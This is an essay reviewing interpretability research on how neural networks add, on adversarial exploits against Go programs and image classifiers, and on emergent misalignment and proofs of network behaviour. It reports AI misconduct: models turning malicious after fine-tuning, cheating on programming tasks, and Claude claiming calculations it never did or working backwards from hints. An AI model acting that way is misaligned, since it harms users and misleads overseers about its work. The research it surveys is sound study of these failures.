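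To test whether GPT-J used the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced its activations with those the helix formula gave for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer 86% as much as restoring the real activations did. Using a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it 37% as much. The researchers also found that attention layers copy the two numbers' helices to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

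Kantamneni and Tegmark say that the models rotate one helix by the other, as in the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate this step and only suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities. The dispute over clocks and pizzas makes this a serious gap. Llama was by far the best of the three models at adding, but the helix for the sum fitted it least well. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method. They have good evidence for the helix, but not enough to support their claim that all three models use the clock algorithm.

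The models' use of circles is also puzzling, since ordinary addition doesn't wrap round and they already have a line to add along. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the line is too imprecise. They fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's representations of numbers, but adding along it got fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%. On a line with so many positions, a tiny error is enough to turn 95 into 94, whereas neighbours on a circle of ten are far apart.

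### A collection of rough rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm in some of the same models. The study covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3.

In the main example, 226 − 68, one neuron is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns in the numbers being subtracted, such as an even first number. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of all the answers that fit their rule, and others pass information to later layers. The right answer, 158, gets the highest score because it fits many rules at once, though no single rule could have picked it out.

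In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to do the arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91% of them to at least one kind of rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy, initially 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems the rule covered and by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

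Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved copies of Pythia from different points in its training. They found that the rules built up gradually and saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method.

Slightly more of the relevant neurons applied to the problems Llama got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer less support. The researchers had expected that Llama might go wrong on problems that too few rules covered. They chose the kinds of rule themselves by looking for recognisable patterns, and they acknowledge that this builds human categories into the result.

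### From August to February

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, where moving halfway round would give the same answer.

They established this by moving activations between prompts at layer 18. When they put the activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they put the activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, for unclear reasons. Across all the months questions, swaps into ordinary sums gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month.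 Questions that came to 9 and to 21 led to different numbers, although both mean September, so the model had not yet subtracted 12 from totals above 12.

The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, do the adding for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups that each handle one circle. Goodfire, where some of the researchers work, gives the steps for 6 + 8. On the circle of two, 6 and 8 are both at 0, so they add to 0. On the circle of five, 6 is at 1 and 8 is at 3, so they add to 4. On the circle of ten, they add to 14, which wraps to 4. These results fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, so the model needs larger circles to choose between them.

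For questions that go no more than one full cycle ahead, Llama gets 82% right for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Most of its errors come when the answer passes the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. Llama often adds correctly even when its final answer is wrong. For example, it gets twenty months after October wrong, but swapping its activations into a sum can reveal that it had reached 30 and failed to turn that into June. It also can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, even though it can count through weeks, years and days. Many people who can read a calendar would also be stumped by "14 modulo 12".

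The steps are familiar too. Many people would work out the date six months after August by adding 6 to 8 and subtracting 12, and Llama's method is closer to this than to picturing a circle of months. The unfamiliar part is the set of circles Llama uses to add 6 and 8. To change the answer by altering these circles, researchers had to make them many times larger than normal, which weakens the evidence for them. Goodfire accepts that the account is incomplete for this reason.

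### Do these accounts compete?

The two accounts largely describe the same kind of mechanism in different amounts of detail. A neuron that takes its input from the circle of ten will respond to sums with a particular last digit, so it will look like a rule about last digits. A neuron that uses the circle of a hundred will respond to a range of sums, so it will look like a rule about size. Many of Nikankin and colleagues' rules may therefore describe how individual neurons respond to the helix.

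Claude's two paths fit the same picture. The table shows how far some other numbers are from 95 on each circle.

| Number | Distance from 95 on the circle of 10 | Distance from 95 on the circle of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | 36° | 3.6° |
| 85 | 0° | 36° |
| 45 | 0° | 180° |

The circle of ten gives the last digit, so it separates 95 from 94 but not from 85. The circle of a hundred gives a rough size, which is enough to tell 95 from 85, though 94 sits almost on top of 95. Claude seems to get 95 by combining these two kinds of information. The link between the circles and Claude is an inference, because Lindsey and colleagues used a different method on a different model and didn't report circles in their account of the sum.

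Researchers still disagree about whether the parts make up an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think circles are only part of the explanation, because many other kinds of feature contribute across the four operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark's own results give this some support, since the helix captured less of what GPT-J used than a general-purpose summary of its activations did for whole-number division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. For addition, though, "bag" understates what Feucht and colleagues found. The 28 neurons also work on months, because the model first turns the months into numbers, and a loose collection of rules for sums wouldn't be expected to do that.

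The small network was a useful but partial guide to the large ones. Both use circles, but the small network would have led researchers to expect a circle of twelve for adding months, and in the large networks they found circles suited to ordinary decimal numbers instead.

### Errors that look human and errors that don't

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is usually off by exactly ten. It is ten too low in 45.7% of these cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the answers that were ten too low were not especially common when the units added up to ten or more. They should have been if GPT-J were forgetting to carry, which is what a teacher would suspect after seeing so many of them.

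The error looks human but is better explained by a process that doesn't resemble human addition. GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall every ten numbers, so 85 and 105 also score well when the answer is 95. The model also scores smaller numbers slightly higher, which would explain why 85 is the more common mistake.

In an experiment posted on a forum, someone asked GPT-4.1 for 1025 modulo 57 and told it to answer with only the number. The model gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. Both answers are impossible, because a remainder after dividing by 57 must be less than 57. The right answer is 56, since 17 times 57 is 969. The person tried every number from 970 to 1025, and the model's most probable answer was usually within three of the right one.

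Someone replied that asking for only the number is like making a person guess immediately, and that the model would have noticed that 59 was impossible if it had been given room to think. The original poster answered that they were worried because a human wouldn't make this mistake, not because the model had made one.

That is slightly too strong. A person who miscalculated 17 times 57 as 966 would subtract it from 1025 and get 59. But she would have done nearly all the work by then, and would probably notice that her remainder was bigger than 57. Without time to calculate, she would know to guess below 57 but have no reason to guess close to 56. GPT-4.1 came close to the answer but broke the easiest rule for a guesser to follow, that the remainder must be below 57. The reply is right that a snap answer is a poor measure of what the model can do, but that doesn't make this answer look human.

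The poster suspected that GPT-4.1 has something like Claude's two paths, with a decent estimate of size but no reliable way to work out the exact number. This is only a guess, since outsiders can't inspect the model's weights. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, made a more ordinary mistake. Its top answer to 15 modulo 7 was 8, which a pupil would get by subtracting seven once instead of twice.

Models make other mistakes on longer sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Every model that didn't run a program became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Other prompts didn't help significantly. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

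Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. Shifting 555,555 one place to the left before adding 123,456 gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. The other is a carrying mistake, where the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

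Language models misalign columns and get carries wrong, as children do, but the details of their errors differ. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three digits. Its tokens group digits in threes from the left, so 1234567890 becomes 123, 456, 789 and 0, whereas people place commas from the right. When Claude Opus 4.1, which seems to use similar tokens, misaligned numbers, it most often shifted one by three places. Grouping digits into tokens can't be the whole cause of misalignment, because models that read one digit at a time misaligned numbers more often overall.

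The carrying mistakes make more sense given that models write from left to right. A pupil who starts with the units has already added the column to the right by the time she needs to know whether it produced a carry, so a column that makes 10 is no harder for her than one that makes 17. A model has to write the first digit before the rest, so it must judge in advance whether there will be a carry. The sum 4,567 + 5,432 is 9,999, but adding 1 to either number changes every digit of the answer. A person who had to write the answer from the left would also find columns that add up to about 10 the hardest.

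Bie and colleagues found that several models were roughly as likely to make these mistakes at one borderline column as at another. Even a 1% chance of error at each borderline column would add up to about a 14% chance of getting the sum wrong if there were 15 such columns, which is typical for numbers of about 75 digits. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models are "neither strictly human-like nor purely compositional", meaning that they don't simply repeat one reliable step as often as the sum requires.

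### Several mechanisms at once

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), offers a way to interpret this mixture. It treats understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguishes three kinds. A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It understands the state of the world when it connects concepts into facts. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a compact procedure that connects them.

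Beckmann and Queloz think that better mechanisms don't necessarily replace worse ones. A single model may have a compact procedure, some shallow shortcuts and some memorised answers, all active together. They therefore think the useful question is which mechanisms handled a particular task, and that it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand something. They see this "parallel exploitation of heterogeneous mechanisms" as one way models differ from people.

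People can also use several methods to add. Someone adding £36 and £59 may notice that the total must be a bit under £100 and must end in 5, and psychologists still disagree about whether adults count or remember when they add 3 and 4. People and models may differ more in what they do when the methods disagree. A person who estimates 92 and then calculates 85 can stop and start again. When a model has to produce its answer in one step, every mechanism contributes to the scores of the possible answers, and the model gives the one with the highest score, even if another scored almost as high. When dividing by 57, the rule that the remainder must be smaller than 57 should override everything else, but if it is only one contribution among many, the others can outweigh it.

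### What Claude's explanation is worth

After Claude answered that 36 + 59 is 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got that answer. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced that conversation too and found the same estimate and last-digit path as before.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude's explanation differed from its method because it learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but it had to find its own way to add internally. We needn't suppose that Claude knew its real method and hid it. A person who says she carried the one usually did, but Claude, like the shoppers choosing stockings, gave a plausible explanation instead of the real one.

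Claude's explanation is still a valid proof that the answer is 95, because anyone can check the steps. But it misdescribes how Claude got the answer, so it would be a bad guide to Claude's mistakes. Someone who believed it would expect errors in sums with a lot of carrying, when the main source of errors might be a poor estimate of the sum's size.

The steps a model writes out before it answers deserve more weight, because they become part of its input and the answer can depend on them, though it doesn't always. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic found features for the square root of 64, as the written steps implied. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but Anthropic found no trace of it in the model's activations. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote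 steps that would lead to it. One way to check whether an answer depends on the written steps is to change a number in them and see whether the answer changes as it should.

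## Whether unfamiliar algorithms fail in unfamiliar ways

Someone who can multiply six-digit numbers in her head can surely add 8 and 7, but inferring easy skills from hard ones can mislead people about a system that works differently from them. Language models' mistakes in arithmetic are a mild example, and the board game Go provides a much worse one.

### How weak players beat the strongest Go programs

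In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. Beginners learn to watch liberties almost at once.

KataGo, a free program published in 2019, learned Go mainly by playing against itself. For a given position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. A search then tries out the suggested moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player, but it practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict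 KataGo's replies.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early and losing on a technicality of the scoring rules, but this worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. The researchers blocked the trick and trained another attacker, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training had taken. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting that the researchers estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million search steps per move, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer.

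The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captures. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before it loses the ring. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's errors as severe mistakes that a human would avoid.

One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's account for general readers, calls him an amateur and describes the strategy as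 simple enough to teach. Other people have since used it against several other top programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### Why rings of stones cause trouble

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on a forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is largely convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information mostly from the points around it. Information from the far end of a group has to travel through many layers. An easy way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total along the group, adding each stone's liberties in turn. This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree, but in a ring the total can return to where it started and be added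 again.

Suppose a ring has three liberties left. Counting around it once gives 3, but continuing around gives 6 and then 9, so a group that is three moves from capture looks very safe. A person could make the same mistake by counting the lamp posts around a park without remembering where she began. Wu pointed out that programmers make it too, when they write code to explore connected points and leave out the check for points already visited. That code works unless the points form a loop.

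Avoiding the error takes a more complicated method, which KataGo's training rarely rewarded. Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand games. He also found that KataGo stops misjudging the position if it is edited to break the ring, even when the stones inside remain surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, but stressed that he had not confirmed it directly.

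Wang and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one position and broke it in the other. The activations stayed fairly similar up to layer 25. In layer 26, a few groups of activations differed sharply, and extra training on rings altered the same groups. That is a good clue to where the problem is, but it doesn't establish that those activations count liberties, let alone count them twice.

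Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested part of Wu's explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by building a Go program without the relay between neighbouring points. They used a vision transformer, in which each layer can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached professional strength, but rings defeated it too. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games. The relay therefore can't be the whole explanation. The rarity of rings could still be a large part of it, since a transformer that learns from its own games will seldom see them either. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because training does little to correct a blind spot when a program's only opponent shares it.

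Wu now says the cause is uncertain. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview from March 2026, he suggests that another rule of thumb may also be involved. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, but some apparent eyes are false because the opponent can eventually force the group to fill them. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by how many of the four points diagonal to it the opponent controls. This rule is nearly always right, but in some groups that loop back on themselves, eyes that appear false work as real ones.

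People also get this wrong when they first see it. According to Wu, they pick up the idea quickly once someone explains it, often from a few examples, whereas a network needs a great many and still gets some arrangements wrong.

### What repairs have achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring already on the board. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated program, the attacker won 47% of 400 games, still by capturing rings.

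Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly. The table shows how often an attacker trained against each defence won when the defending program used 65,536 search steps per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay people. The vision transformer is weaker, and the researchers estimate that it needs about half of those 65,536 steps to play as well as the best humans.

| Defence | Games won by the attacker |
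|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% |

In the second defence, the researchers repeatedly trained an attacker against KataGo and then trained KataGo to resist it. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against but lost to the next one. The later attacks differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A human player would hardly notice these differences, and they make the attack no harder to defend against, but KataGo's earlier training didn't reliably carry over to the new attacks.

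Practice on rings also didn't protect against other flaws. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games, at a modest search setting, without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal.

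The repairs did increase the computing power needed for an attack. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it faced, won 81% of games when that program searched 512 steps per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a program that resists all of them.

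Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the underlying problem unsolved, because fights between groups can vary in so many ways that some arrangement will always be missing from the training games. KataGo's training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026. The published attacks were on older networks, so their win rates may not apply to the new ones.

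A match in July 2026 gives an idea of how large the gap between KataGo's ordinary and worst-case performance has been. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, used ordinary play to beat the program by two games to one with a head start of two stones, after studying it for months. Some analysts had thought he might need six. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by calm play for territory, and that even afterwards he wasn't confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. By contrast, an amateur who knew about the rings had beaten an earlier version after giving it nine stones.

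KataGo's normal games gave little sign of this weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before them. Rings aren't the only example. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another program stronger than top professionals, often mishandled ladders, a capturing pattern that novices learn early.

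The case is strong evidence that people's intuitions about an unfamiliar system can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence that the system's method was unlike a person's. If Wu's first explanation is right, KataGo was counting liberties, as people do, and made a mistake that anyone can understand. The failure was surprising because it persisted in such a strong player, whereas a person who made the same mistake would have been corrected long before reaching that level.

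### Patterns that predict the right answer

Image classifiers fail in a way that looks even stranger. A researcher can change a photograph of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network that classified the original correctly will classify the new version as a cat. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples, and many people took the errors they cause for simple malfunctions.

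In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are often responding to real but faint patterns in photographs. These patterns, which they call non-robust features, help to predict what a photograph shows, but a tiny alteration can reverse them. People rely on features such as ears and whiskers, which survive small changes. Training that rewards only correct labels does not favor whiskers over a faint pattern that predicts cats equally well.

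In one experiment, the researchers altered pictures so that a network would misclassify them, then relabelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. If the network now classified a dog as a cat, they labelled the picture "cat". In one version they chose the wrong answers at random, so the visible animal gave no clue to the label. The labels would have looked like nonsense to a person. Yet new networks trained on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They could only have learned this from the faint patterns added by the alterations, so those patterns must also be useful for classifying ordinary pictures.

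The researchers also made a collection of pictures that kept only the features that survive small changes. Networks given ordinary training on these pictures gained some resistance to adversarial alterations, unlike networks trained the same way on the original pictures. Pushing a network towards the features people use can therefore make it more reliable, at least against this kind of attack.

Later work has limited the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the faint patterns are less useful than normal ones because a network can't learn equally good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some attacks exploit predictive patterns but attributes others, which it calls adversarial bugs, to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Separately trained networks are likely to share a weakness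 that comes from patterns in the data, so checking one against another won't help much, but a fault in one network's weights may be absent from another's.

The faint patterns can influence people too. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, showed people altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People were somewhat more likely than chance to choose the version altered to make a network classify it as a cat. The influence is slight, and nobody confidently calls a dog a cat because of it. But it suggests that people detect some of these patterns and give them very little weight, whereas networks may give them enough weight to decide the answer.

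### Do networks and people make the same mistakes?

Attacks are extreme cases, and a user may care more about everyday errors. Two systems could each get 90% of pictures right and fail on completely different ones, so their accuracy doesn't show whether their errors overlap. Researchers therefore measure error consistency, which is how much more often two systems are both right or both wrong on the same picture than they would be by chance.

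If one system is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong in a proportion pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of cases. Call this the expected agreement. Error consistency is then a version of a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The measure is 0 when the systems agree as often as chance predicts, 1 when they succeed and fail on exactly the same items, and negative when they agree less often than chance predicts.

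Suppose a person labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and a network labels 80 correctly. If their errors are independent, the expected share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74.

| Pictures both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The last row shows the highest possible score for this pair, because the person makes only ten mistakes. If the person were right 95% of the time and the network 60%, the score couldn't exceed 0.15 even if the network misidentified every picture the person did. A low score can therefore mean that two systems work differently or just that one is much more accurate than the other.

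*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which introduced the measure for this purpose, found that image networks made very similar errors to each other but agreed with people only slightly more than chance would predict. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of such low scores to differences in accuracy. It compared networks with monkeys' brains, using simple classifiers to identify what was in each picture from brain recordings. The average error consistency was 0.13 between a network and a brain, 0.23 between two networks, and 0.22 between two monkeys.

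On those figures, two monkeys share few mistakes, though more than a network and a monkey do. People may not agree closely either. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), people judged what would activate parts of an image network, and agreement scores between participants reached only about 0.40. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results are a reason not to treat "human errors" as a single fixed set. The 2025 paper also found that networks trained on richer collections of pictures matched the monkeys' brains less well on a finer measure, which counts somewhat against the view that better training makes representations converge on ours.

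Low error consistency can be useful. In the example above, a network whose errors were unrelated to the person's would share only two of them, so she could catch most of its mistakes by checking its answers. If the network resembled her as closely as possible, neither would catch any of her ten mistakes. Resemblance can therefore make a network's failures easier to predict while making the network less useful as a second opinion.

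### Does making networks more human-like make them more reliable?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 computer vision models. They measured how closely each model's representations matched people's and how well it learned new categories from a handful of examples (few-shot learning). They found the U-shaped relationship that a mathematical analysis had led them to expect. Models that matched people very well or very badly tended to learn better than those in between.

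The models closest to people were also more robust to natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that happen to fool networks, and to pictures of a different kind from those they had trained on. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that matching human representations is often sufficient for learning from little data and generalising well, but not necessary. Some of the least human-like models, on the other arm of the U, also learned well, which supports the claim that matching is not necessary. The claim that it is often sufficient is less secure, because the researchers compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides their resemblance to people. A good training method might cause both the resemblance and the robustness.

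Deliberately changing a model's representations is a better test. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) note that people organise things at several levels, so that a spaniel is also a dog and an animal, while vision models capture some of these levels poorly. They trained one model to imitate people's judgements of which images are similar, then used it as a teacher to adjust the representations of other models. The adjusted models agreed better with people on a range of similarity tasks, and they generalised better and were more robust on pictures unlike their training data.

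This is the best evidence that resemblance can improve reliability, because the researchers changed the models themselves, but it covers only one kind of task. A vision model is right when it gives the label a person would give, so a model that groups things as people do has an advantage. In Go, by contrast, the rules determine who wins, and KataGo became stronger than people without learning from human games. Human similarity judgements also contain useful information about the world, which might help a model even if it doesn't resemble us in other ways.

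Resembling human thinking wouldn't necessarily have prevented KataGo's failure either. A program with exactly the human concept of a liberty could still lose count of the liberties in a ring, as people can. The programmers needed to know that rings were a problem, and they learned this when an attacking program, itself a strange and incompetent player, searched for weaknesses. People could then predict when KataGo would fail better than its own estimates did, although nobody had worked out how it judged a position.

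The evidence suggests that knowing where a system's method fails matters more than whether the method resembles human thinking. Resemblance seems to help where people define the right answers, and it gives users a better first guess about which cases will be hard. But a list of known failures isn't enough, because KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring after it had learned to handle the old ones. A confirmed account of the cause would be more useful, since developers could use it to identify which untested positions to worry about. Wu's explanation would have let them do this if it had been complete. It led people to hope that a different design would solve the problem, but the transformer also lost to rings.

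## Whether safety needs resemblance, understanding or neither

Thinking like a human does not make an agent safe, since some people do serious harm. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 of his patients over about 23 years, and many of them had liked and trusted him. They knew how doctors generally think but could not work out from that what Shipman wanted.

A language model could be dangerous in an equally familiar way. It was trained on a lot of text about villains, and a little extra training can be enough to make it act like one.

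### Bad advice and bad characters

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model with 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained only to give wrong advice about car maintenance first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.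 Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice, while correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect.

The researchers also got the effect by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers. A reward is only a number and carries far less information than 6,000 written examples, so this result suggests that the model already had a representation of the malicious character and that training only had to strengthen it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

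To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment. Ten had a particularly strong effect. The strongest of these was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm.

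Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, which is also part of the persona selection model. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, which reduces the loss. The model also picks up that character's other habits.

The fault is human-like only up to a point. The character is familiar from crime fiction, but a mechanic who gives bad advice about brakes doesn't usually go on to recommend bank robbery. GPT-4o also changed faster than most criminals do, giving almost no misaligned answers after fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code.

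### Is a recognisable fault easier to find?

A fault that resembles a stock villain ought to be easier to detect than one nobody has a word for. Some of the OpenAI results seem to support this. The change in the toxic persona feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. The feature also gave early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning answers were bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions. The score did not rise until a quarter of the answers were bad for health advice, or three-quarters for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become more deceptive, though it too scored zero on the 44 questions.

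However, none of these results depended on the feature's name, so an alarm attached to it would have worked equally well if nobody had known what it represented. The name is more useful earlier, when somebody has to decide which features need an alarm. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search without the 44 questions, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 that rose most. Someone reading descriptions of those 100 would probably pick out "toxic speech". She might well pass over "understatement", another of the ten that could cause misalignment, and would have even less reason to pick out a feature nobody could describe.

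So it's plausible that a recognisable fault is easier to find, but the experiment had no unfamiliar fault for comparison. It was also an easy case, as the researchers acknowledge. They already knew about the misbehaviour, it happened often, another model could detect it, and the fine-tuning had been brief.

Recognising the character also doesn't tell anyone exactly what the model will do. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the effect is broad but uneven. In that study, a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could partly predict how well it would answer each one afterwards, without anyone having to identify a character.

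### A proof about a network that finds the largest number

At the other extreme, a network can work quite differently from a person but come with a mathematical guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A person would go through the list and remember the largest number so far. The networks process all four at once and give each a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, so 60 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 59 and more than 200,000 times the weight of 50. The networks then blend the numbers in proportion to their weights, and the largest usually dominates the result.

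The networks got 99.92% of lists right on average. Anyone can prove how accurate a particular network is by running it on all 16,777,216 possible lists, without understanding how it works. But each extra number in the list makes this check take at least 64 times longer, so no computer could finish it for lists of twenty numbers.

Understanding the network makes a shorter proof possible. The network blends numbers by weight, so in the list 10, 25, 60, 40, the combined influence of the 10 and the 25 lies between that of two 10s and that of two 25s. If the network outputs 60 for both 10, 10, 60, 40 and 25, 25, 60, 40, whatever the order of the first three numbers, it must also output 60 for 10, 25, 60, 40. Nobody then needs to check that list or millions of others like it.

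An even shorter proof uses the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. Numbers well below the largest all get very little weight, so the researchers can treat them as a group and check only the worst case.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the network's workings | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
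| How the network blends numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how the weights depend on size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third guarantees much less because its explanation isn't exact. The weights also depend very slightly on other things, and a proof that ignores these has to assume their worst possible effect. Among proofs of similar length, those whose simplified description fitted the network better generally gave stronger guarantees. A poor explanation leads to a long proof or a weak guarantee, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations.

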